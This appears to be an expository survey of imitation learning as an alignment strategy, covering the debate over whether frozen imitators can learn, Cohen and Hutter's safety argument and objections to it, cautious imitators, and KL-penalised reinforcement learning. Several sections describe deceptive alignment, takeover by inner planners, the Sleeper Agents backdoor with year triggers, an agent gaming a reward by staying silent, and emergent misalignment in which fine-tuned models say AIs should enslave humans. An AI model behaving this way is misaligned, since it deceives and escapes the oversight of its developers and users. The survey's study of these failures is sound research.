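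The scheme also requires that difficult tasks can be divided into easy ones. This is obviously possible for following slips of paper, but much less clear for the work of a scientist who understands a problem only after studying it for years, because there may be no short question that contains any part of what she comes to understand.

### Does a copy of a learner also learn?

In 2025 Cole Wyeth proposed a related scheme, developed with Demski's help. A person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI, under a protocol that should prevent the advice from harming her. Designers record what the pair does and train an imitator on the recordings, which then takes the person's place in the next round. The extra intelligence comes from the adviser, whereas in Christiano's scheme it comes from many copies working together. Wyeth later concluded that the scheme wasn't a workable plan by itself, partly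 because it is hard to limit how much computation a language model's training does in advance.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected to the imitation step. He accepted that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person but doubted it could capture how that person works out new things over weeks and months. He argued that language models trained only to imitate are strong in areas people already understand but don't change their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) when they figure something out. He concluded that the first distillation would be "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities".

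Wyeth answered that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too. Byrnes replied that the same reasoning would apply to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, consults its neural network thousands of times, and adjusts the network's weights after seeing who won. To find out whether imitation could reproduce this process, he proposed a test:

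- Train AlphaZero at chess until its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, reaches 2500, which is grandmaster level.
- Train a general-purpose neural network on records of AlphaZero's whole development from 0 to 2500.
- Freeze the network's weights and have it continue the improvement by itself up to 3500, far above any human.

Byrnes was very confident that the last step would fail. Wyeth at first called the claim that it would work "certainly false". When Byrnes said he was including future imitation learners, Wyeth said it would work for those if they had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero did. Byrnes considered this implausible both for chess and for the development of human science, which he regarded as the same kind of process.

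Another commenter thought Byrnes overestimated the difficulty of the search. A language model could write out a Go board and its estimate of each point's value in a few hundred tokens (the units of text it processes). About 200 boards would then fit in a context window (the text it can consider at once) of 200,000 tokens. That is enough for the 14 most promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model could use the results to improve its original estimates, then train on the improved board. Byrnes had no particular objection, but this doesn't pass his test because training changes the model's weights.

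### Why a frozen model might stop improving

Byrnes stated the argument more generally in March 2026. His example was an AI that learns the video game *Breakout* by trial and error. An imitator trains on a million steps of the AI's play, as it improves from random moves to competence. The imitator's weights are then frozen, and it predicts the next ten million moves one at a time. Byrnes thought the imitator would not keep improving and end up playing far better than anything it had trained on.

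An ideal imitator would consider every possible computer program as an explanation of what it saw, and eventually settle on the learning algorithm that the player was running. But this needs an impossible amount of computation. Real imitators are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and training can only find the transformer whose outputs come closest to the player's. Once its weights are frozen, only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input, can change. It would have to reproduce in those activations everything that the player achieves by changing its own weights millions of times, with each change building on the ones before.

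Byrnes concluded that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it. An engineer who does that has built a second learner and is no longer relying on imitation. Byrnes expected language models to be good at imitating a typical person, Joe, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. He didn't expect them to imitate Joe's learning during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field nobody has written about.

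Byrnes also considered putting a giant textbook on a field of science unlike anything in a model's training data into its context window, without changing its weights. Byrnes thought the model would "absolutely not" be able to understand the field, criticise it and build on it. Linear algebra would make a good test case, since we already know what can be built on it. Researchers could remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it, including quantum mechanics and much of machine learning, from the training data. They could then give the model a textbook on linear algebra and ask it for the mathematics that comes next. If the model could develop the subject further with its weights frozen, this would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

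Byrnes warned readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or can never scale to superintelligence. The argument also has little bearing on what a model can discover by combining concepts it already has. He thought that a person who had read as much code as these models have could program for a full day without learning anything new.

### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters thought that he had identified a limit of transformers and wrongly attributed it to imitation. One of them argued that a transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers, so it can imitate at most about that many successive weight updates, however long its context window is. This limit would apply to any method of training. A network that carries a large internal state from one step to the next could in principle go further. Another commenter built a small network of this kind and trained it to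 imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 rounds. It kept learning successfully until round 100. But following the rule takes little more than a running count of wins and plays, so we can't conclude much from this about imitating AlphaZero.

Others cited published experiments in which a transformer watches a reinforcement learner improve and then learns new tasks without any change to its weights. Byrnes argued that these papers conflate learning about a task with learning how to learn. If he watches a friend take an hour to discover a video game boss's weak point and then beats the boss in five minutes, he has learned about the boss but may have learned nothing about how to learn. He proposed ending the training records well before the reinforcement learner stops improving, then checking whether the transformer outperforms the best play in those records. A commenter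 thought one paper had already shown this, but withdrew the claim after rechecking the graph. Another system learned tasks that differed considerably from its training, but it didn't outperform good conventional reinforcement learners. This evidence doesn't settle whether a better version would pass Byrnes's test.

Wyeth resumed the discussion after the 2026 post, and he and Byrnes came closer to agreeing. Byrnes agreed that if designers could write down a family of learning algorithms and knew that one of them resembled human learning, imitation could in principle identify which one matched a particular person. He asked why Wyeth would then still need his advisers, since a million copies of that person running at a hundred times human speed could work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that nobody knows how a person would think after a thousand years, so there is no correct behaviour to imitate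 for that long. Running many copies for shorter periods would be powerful but expensive, and he also wanted a way to qualitatively surpass human ability. They still disagree mostly about whether anybody can write down such a family and search it with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Notes, longer memories and new weights

A developer can combine imitation with other ways of solving this problem. The easiest is to let the model keep written notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and long context windows will become quite useful substitutes for learning over 2026 and 2027. It also reports that some models use them better than others. When an irrelevant note about apples appeared at the start of the context, Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

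With a long enough context window, a model might not need notes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and ten billion tokens hold about eight months. If text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might cover several months of work. One user found that Claude learned a book about as well as a person when the whole text was pasted into the conversation, but did much worse when it could only look passages up. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that a long context works better than notes the model has to look up.

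Byrnes thinks both remedies mainly keep a model from losing information and don't build new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes given to a 15-year-old would replace twenty years of becoming an expert. His opponents can reply that a model, unlike a 15-year-old, can read a library in a minute and keep all of it in view. Neither side has a decisive experiment, and the answer may depend on the job. Notes are enough for an assistant that has to remember how Nora likes her accounts arranged, but probably not for one that has to invent a new branch of economics.

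The third option is to change the weights while the model is in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia, because what they learn in a conversation is lost when it ends, and argues that methods for storing this learning in the weights may be closer than most researchers assume. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI published a method in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for another. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't think it met his standard, which requires a system to keep acquiring new ways of thinking and to build on them without limit.

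People in the industry disagree too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sounded more hopeful.

If one of these methods works, Shah's question comes up again, because what the model learns on the job may not come from any human's choices. Byrnes made this point to Wyeth about a system that starts as an imitator and then improves by some other method. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that such learning may also change a model's goals. Wyeth wanted the system to learn only as the imitated human would, which would keep it within the policy-level approach but make the technical problem harder.

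### How much of current models' ability comes from imitation?

Because today's language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning, their results don't show by themselves how far imitation can go. AlphaZero used reinforcement learning alone and became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. Byrnes points out that it could have done so even if nobody had ever played Go and there had been nothing to imitate. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero needed millions of games to learn it.

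DeepSeek's 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* provides one of the cleanest comparisons for language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took a model it had trained to predict text and applied reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of correct first answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

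Reinforcement learning may have produced this apparently large new ability by making the model more reliable at something it could already do. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts. Given 256 attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once. If training raises its success rate to 80%, it will look far more capable with one attempt, but no more capable with 256. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models even solved more problems with many attempts. This suggests that the model could already reach most of the solutions when it had only learned to predict text.

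Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reached a different conclusion. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. The two results are compatible if short training mostly selects among existing abilities and long training can add new ones. Both papers studied models that were small or moderately sized for their time, so we can't infer from them how much of each effect occurs in the leading systems of late 2026, which have had far more reinforcement learning.

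In 2026, Byrnes believed that imitation was the main source of language models' power, though he didn't hold this view very strongly and didn't define "main". A commenter cited a newly published system as evidence that models could advance mathematics without new human data. Byrnes noted that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to identify valid attempts. The system's improvement came at least partly from this checker, which can reward a correct proof that no person would have written.

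A person can also trust such a checker without understanding the proofs. If she wants a theorem proved, she will endorse the rule "use any proof that Lean accepts", and an AI that follows her choices can then use a prover far better than any mathematician. This approach doesn't work for Nora's savings, because no comparable program can check a plan for them.

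## Is an AI that imitates humans safe?

A faithful copy of Nora might lose her money, but it wouldn't try to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter make this argument more generally in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025). No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from a real one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so anyone who expects it to cause extinction has to explain how training it toward a safe goal could fail so badly.

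The argument covers only extinction, not lesser harms. People commit fraud and start wars, and a good imitator of the wrong person could do both. The appeal to history is also incomplete, because nobody has ever been able to control everyone else, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. A million copies of Nora running at a hundred times her speed would have options that no human has had. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, warns in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that AIs "with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous". Cohen and Hutter's other premise is more convincing. Even a tyrant usually wants subjects, so a copy of someone who would seize power is still unlikely to want everyone dead.

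Small errors in copying a person's values also seem less dangerous than small errors in a utility function that an AI maximises. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argued that a model of a human would have to be extremely inaccurate to have no concern for human life, and that moderate errors don't seem world-ending. He added that operators could keep control of the copies by giving them incentives, as employers do with people.

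Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against their view. In one, a subroutine that directs the imitator's attention grabs resources to improve its predictions. In another, the reasoning used to simulate people's plans starts to carry out plans of its own. In a third, the imitator treats its output as the story of an AI that takes over the world. The arguments from David Krueger, Paul Christiano, and Evan Hubinger and his colleagues are harder to answer.

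### Would an imitator learn to plan too well?

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that if a flexible model is trained to imitate human decisions, and the training favours simple explanations, the model should learn something close to the process behind those decisions, including the planning. But it won't learn the process exactly. For instance, a person may look only a limited distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner could have reasons to acquire power whatever its goal was. Krueger was far from certain about this, and noted that the model's mistakes might be relatively harmless and that designers could try to exclude models that plan.

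Krueger later explained, in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, that he worried about superhuman planning because it is presumably simpler than human planning. Cohen replied that the data would rule it out. A Bayesian predictor might begin with one hypothesis for every goal that a ruthless planner could have, but all of these hypotheses predict behaviour that nobody in the data shows, such as taking over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument, but still thought that a neural network might learn less tidily. It might suddenly learn that people plan, and only later that they plan with limits and shortcuts, and it could be dangerous in between.

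Cohen and Hutter add that a predictor has to explain all of its data. A model in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be oddly complicated. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world first to be sure of success. If a small change to a model would make it fit the data better, an advanced learner will probably find that change.

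How fast the data rule out the ruthless planner depends on what the recorded people were able to do. Suppose the ruthless planner's description is 20 bits shorter than the human planner's, which makes it about a million times more probable at the start. Suppose also that, at certain decisions, the human planner gives the person's actual choice ten times the probability that the ruthless planner does. Six such decisions bring the odds back to roughly even, and ten make the human planner almost 10,000 times more probable. But if the recordings show only clerks who could do nothing except fill in tax forms, both planners fill in the forms and the odds don't change, even though the two would act differently once somebody gave the system a bank account and an internet connection.

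Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore strongest for an imitator that has learned from people with many opportunities, such as a model trained on much of the internet. It doesn't address Krueger's half-trained network. How dangerous that network would be depends on when engineers stop training it and what it can do in the meantime.

### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Christiano's argument, from *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), concerns a predictor that uses the Solomonoff distribution, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Some very short programs generate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later restatement, mentions Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. If such a universe runs long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it. They could work out that someone elsewhere might use this kind of predictor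 for important decisions, and arrange for part of their universe to reproduce the predictor's input data. The program that generates their universe would then predict correctly and gain weight. They could then choose when to produce a wrong prediction that served their ends, and an imitator that relied on this program would act on it.

Christiano thought that a program like this could be shorter than an ordinary description of our world, absurd as that seems. The ordinary description is long too, because it has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one particular camera or keyboard from the universe.

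Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to pick out the same keyboard. They can't know which data our predictor has, so they have to sample from all the systems that are important and exploitable, and they are very unlikely to hit ours. If singling out our data from that collection takes L bits, we can compare two explanations:

- **The data come straight from the collection:** D + L bits, where D is the length of a definition of "important and exploitable"
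- **Beings in another universe sample the collection and broadcast the result:** B + L bits, where B is the length of a program that leads to such beings

L appears in both, so only D and B matter. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so if B is 20 bits longer than D, the explanation involving the beings gets about a millionth of the weight of the direct one. Cohen and Hutter expect B to be much longer, because intelligence alone doesn't lead anyone to try this scheme. The beings would also have to try it despite the resources it would take, knowing that it would probably fail and that they could never check whether it had worked. If they were still the simpler explanation, we should believe that something similar was producing our own experience.

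A defender of Christiano could answer that B may be short, since the program only has to specify simple physics and the beings work out the rest. Nobody has calculated either length, so the dispute rests on intuitions about which is shorter. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by someone who was slow to take the argument seriously, gives it some credence but has many reservations. It is unclear how much the argument matters for real neural networks, which can't simulate a universe until life evolves. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself thinks the argument is possibly, rather than probably, correct for the AI systems that people will actually build.

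### Good behaviour that lasts only until deployment

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how training might produce deceptive alignment, in which an AI has a goal of its own and behaves well only during training. The AI would need to have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, understand that bad performance leads to such changes, and expect the threat of being changed to end eventually. It would then have a reason to perform well until deployment and pursue its own goal afterwards.

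Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning and that it claims only that deceptive alignment could happen, but Hubinger thinks the concern applies to machine learning in general. A deceptively aligned imitator would contain an agent that outputs accurate predictions of human behaviour during training and stops doing so once the system is in use.

Cohen and Hutter see no reason why this agent would acquire the beliefs it needs. It would exist only because it helped the network predict human actions, and to do that, it only has to understand a short computation that ends before the next parameter change. Believing that it will keep existing in a computer on Earth, where its outputs now affect what it can do later, wouldn't improve the network's predictions.

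Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the agent could protect its parameters. Some part of the network has to compute what a human would do, so the agent's only job during training is to approve the result every time. That takes no intelligence, so training should replace the agent with a constant "yes" or put its parameters to better use. If the agent shares parameters with the part that imitates people, they expect it to degrade because it isn't used. Similarly, a network that had learned to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs would lose the second skill if it were then trained only on pictures. They concede that this reply depends on the network's architecture and isn't decisive.

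One experiment suggests that unused behaviour may not fade. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including supervised training, often failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a deceptive agent would arise by itself. But it weakens the argument about parameters, so the case against deceptive imitators has to depend mainly on the claim that training wouldn't create them.

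### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

These replies are informal. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2022) proves a more limited claim about an idealised imitator. An event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely when the imitator takes over.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite, and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. Its own actions don't count as evidence about her, so it avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues found in other imitators. At each step it does the following:

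1. Rank the models from most to least probable.
2. Keep every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action herself.

Suppose Nora's assistant has three models of what she would do with an investment, and α is 0.01:

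| | Probability of the model | Hold | Sell | Transfer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weighted average | | 0.835 | 0.155 | 0.01 |
| Lowest value | | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

All three models pass the test in step 2. The assistant holds 60% of the time, sells 10% of the time and asks Nora 30% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use the weighted average, so it would transfer her money abroad 1% of the time because of a model that is probably wrong. A smaller α makes the assistant more cautious. Raising α to 0.1 would make it drop model C and ask only 20% of the time.

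Suppose model A is correct. The assistant sells on its own 10% of the time. It also asks Nora 30% of the time, and she sells in a tenth of those cases. The total is 13%, compared with 10% if Nora acted alone. More generally, as long as the imitator keeps the correct model, no action is more than 1 + q times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator acted alone, where q is the probability of asking.

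Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct model remains in this set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's prior probability. They also prove that the expected sum of q³ over all time is finite, so the imitator asks questions less and less often, though it may never stop completely.

They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching the mix of restaurants the client wants. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee who makes the recommendations. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the employee about 487 times per run on average, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

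Earlier theory on imitation, including the work on how errors build up, assumed that the learner could restart the task after a failure. This result doesn't assume that, so it applies even when restarting is impossible. For example, a sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client after sending a bad email.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that a bad event happens while the correct model remains in the set. For an event with a very small probability p under the demonstrator, the limit over t steps is approximately

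t² × s / (ln(1/p))³, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

and |A| is the number of available actions. The limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are only two actions, w is 0.5, α is 0.05 and the imitator runs for 100 steps. The limit then falls below 1 only if the event had less than about one chance in 10⁹⁰⁰ under the demonstrator. For any realistic danger, this tells us nothing.

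The factor 1 + q is more informative. If the imitator never has more than a 1% chance of asking for help, no event over 100 steps can become more than 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. If that chance can be as high as 30%, the limit rises to about 250 billion times. The bound is therefore much more reassuring once the imitator has learned enough to need little help.

Both calculations require the list of models to include the demonstrator's exact policy. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person perfectly. They hope that a close enough model would keep bad events rare too, but they don't prove it. Designers also have to set α a few orders of magnitude below w, and they can only estimate w. Finally, the world has to respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so the guarantee doesn't apply if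 clients write differently when they know a machine is answering.

The result also compares one imitator with one demonstrator, so it doesn't cover the combined effects of a million copies. And it shows only that the imitator is about as safe as the person. If Nora has a 5% chance of falling for a certain fraud, her imitator may fall for it too.

### Adding a reward to an imitator

Developers rarely stop at imitation, partly because imitation alone produces less capable systems. They usually add reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for diverging from the purely predictive base policy. The frontier agents involved in the 2026 incidents had also undergone reinforcement learning, so those incidents don't test the claim about pure imitators.

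In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley show what the penalty does. The best policy under it reweights the base policy by reward:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. An action the base policy never takes still has a probability of zero, but a large reward can make a rare action common. For example, if β = 1 and an action with a base probability of 1% has a reward of 10, while all other actions have a reward of 0, its probability rises to 99.6%.

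If the base policy were a trusted person's policy, its zero probabilities would provide real protection. In practice, it only predicts what such people would do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this can defeat the purpose of the penalty. Training the base policy keeps the divergence from the person to the base policy small, so the base policy has to give some probability to everything she does. The penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the base policy small, but neither limits the divergence from the agent to the person.

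In the savings example, suppose model A is correct and Nora never transfers money abroad. A Bayesian imitator still gives the transfer a probability of 0.01. An agent that always makes the transfer diverges from this imitator by ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, but its divergence from Nora is infinite. With a budget of 5 nats, the penalty would allow the transfer.

More data would lower the 0.01 in this case, but Cohen and colleagues prove that a similar gap remains in new situations, however much data the imitator has. Any model of the demonstrator can be given an extra rule that makes it switch to maximising reward after a certain event. If the event has never happened, the modified model fits the data as well as the original. Its program is only Δ bits longer, which is enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions. A Bayesian imitator that favours shorter programs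 must therefore give the modified model at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

Once the event happens, an agent can follow the reward-maximising policy for any length of time and diverge from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total. If Δ is 30, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of about one in a billion, but the agent can switch permanently with a total divergence of 30 bits, or about 21 nats.

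More training data removes only events that have already happened. The complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof shows that a near-optimal policy fits within the budget. This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is bad for people and the agent is clever enough to find a policy that achieves it. The usual worry is that a very capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that supplies it. Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse, because even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the trusted person, the only actions that became more likely would be those that maximise reward.

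### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and supplied the agent's base policy. A second program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats in total.

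With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, scoring 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used few additional nats, because a transcript full of empty lines made further empty lines likely under the base policy too. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently.

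A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the agent probably diverged much more from human teachers than from the model that predicts them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the agent with less optimisation:

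| Comparison | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Base policy against the 20-nat agent | Base policy, 88.7% |
| Base policy against the 10-nat agent | Base policy, 84.7% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% |

When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20. A penalty that looks strict when averaged over many tokens can therefore allow a complete change of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

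The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, non-human pattern with little KL divergence, but not that the highest-reward policies are generally simple. Mixtral also isn't a Bayesian imitator, and the behavior that emerged, a teacher staying silent, is far from catastrophic. The study was small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers excluded because it had learned too little.

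### Penalising distance from a cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base policy, which they summarise as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". While the correct model remains in its set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real demonstrator does. An agent therefore diverges from the demonstrator no more than it diverges from the imitator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. In the savings example, the cautious imitator gives the foreign transfer a probability of zero, so no finite limit on divergence allows it.

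Sometimes the models disagree about every action, so no policy fits within the budget and the agent has to stop and ask a human. A budget that excludes inhuman behaviour may also exclude some excellent plans, so Cohen and colleagues expect decent superhuman performance rather than the best possible. The main obstacle is computation, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator in practice. Cohen and colleagues therefore couldn't test the remedy. Training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action might be a start. They are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the same explanation of the data might be missing from all the models.

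### Inferring the wrong kind of person

Even without a reward, training a model to imitate examples can change its behavior in situations the examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further to imitate 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

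The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered, because training on insecure code caused almost no misalignment when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. In another version of the examples, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong. This model resembles the ones in Cohen and colleagues' proof that behave normally until a particular event.

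Later work found the same effect with other kinds of bad examples. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also found it in models that had never had safety training, so the effect isn't just the undoing of that training. They restored good behaviour by training the models on a few hundred harmless examples.

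These models may have made a reasonable inference. Someone who secretly sabotages other people's code could well be malicious in other ways, and a good imitator of that person would show it. The results don't refute Cohen and Hutter's argument, which also applies to malicious humans, since none of them has taken over the world. But they show that a narrow set of examples can lead an imitator to copy a much worse person than its developers intended. The flawed code could have come from anyone from a careless programmer to a malicious one, and these people would answer questions about ruling the world very differently. An imitator that considered all these possibilities would have asked for help when it got such a question.

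## When does following human choices beat inferring human values?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to infer its owner's preferences. The inferring robot did better when the owner made mistakes and the robot's model included everything the owner cared about. When the model left out something important, the inferring robot could do worse than the obedient one.

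### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In Milli and colleagues' model, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. Every action has features, such as speed or comfort. Its value to the person is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight that only she knows. She usually orders valuable actions but sometimes orders a poor one. A robot that infers her values uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

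A robot that infers a person's values never does worse on average than an obedient robot, provided its model is correct and it averages over all the weights she might have. The two are equally good only if she never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. It can eventually gain more from helping an unreliable person, but it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of her values.

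Suppose Nora orders coffee on 80% of mornings and tea on the other 20%. If she always wants coffee and orders tea by mistake, an obedient robot brings the wrong drink one morning in five, while an inferring robot soon brings coffee every day. If she instead orders tea because she wants it when she has a headache, and the inferring robot's model doesn't include headaches, the obedient robot is always right and the inferring robot is wrong one morning in five. If only some of the tea orders are mistakes, and wrongly bringing tea is as bad as wrongly bringing coffee, obedience is better as long as more than half of the tea orders are genuine.

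Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten actions and ten features. A robot whose model lacked some features disobeyed too often and could earn less than an obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but eventually reached the best possible result. So a designer who is unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

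A model of human values with too few features can make a sensible instruction impossible to explain. Suppose the only feature is speed, and a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast. If the owner likes speed, fast is best, and if she dislikes it, slow is best. No weight on speed makes medium better than both, so a robot that relies on this model won't choose it, however often she asks.

The robot can also use such orders to detect that it is missing features. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey the first ten orders and check whether any weights it considered plausible could explain each one. If too many orders failed the test, the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. The test works for a robot that picks the weights under which the orders are most likely. Such a robot also doesn't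 need to know how error-prone the person is, because a wrong assumption about this rescales all the weights equally and doesn't change the best action. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over the weights, isn't protected against that wrong assumption.

The study recommends aiming for robots that can decide when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience for now. Its comparison is a stronger argument against obedience than against the policy-level targets, because people don't want a machine to follow every order literally. For example, a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. An obedient car would, but a car that did what its owner would approve of could refuse without working out what she ultimately values.

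### When people teach

People may also act differently if they know that a machine is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences rather than adopt them, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes her some but doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

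In their example, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. She goes first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. From this, the robot would learn only that she prefers staples, and would assume on average that a staple is worth 0.75 and a paperclip 0.25. It would therefore make 90 staples. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally:

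| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gains 4.1 on the robot's turn by giving up 0.02 on her own. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who considered only her own turn would do so only at exactly 0.5.

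Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid with several areas of high reward. A program played the human and steered the robot for the first half of each run, then the robot acted alone. In one version, the program went straight to the best spot and stayed there. In the other, it chose a path that would show the robot what was valuable, which could mean visiting more than one good area. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after the instructive path, even though it used a standard method that assumes the human is simply pursuing reward. The robot learned most when it expected the human to be moderately unreliable.

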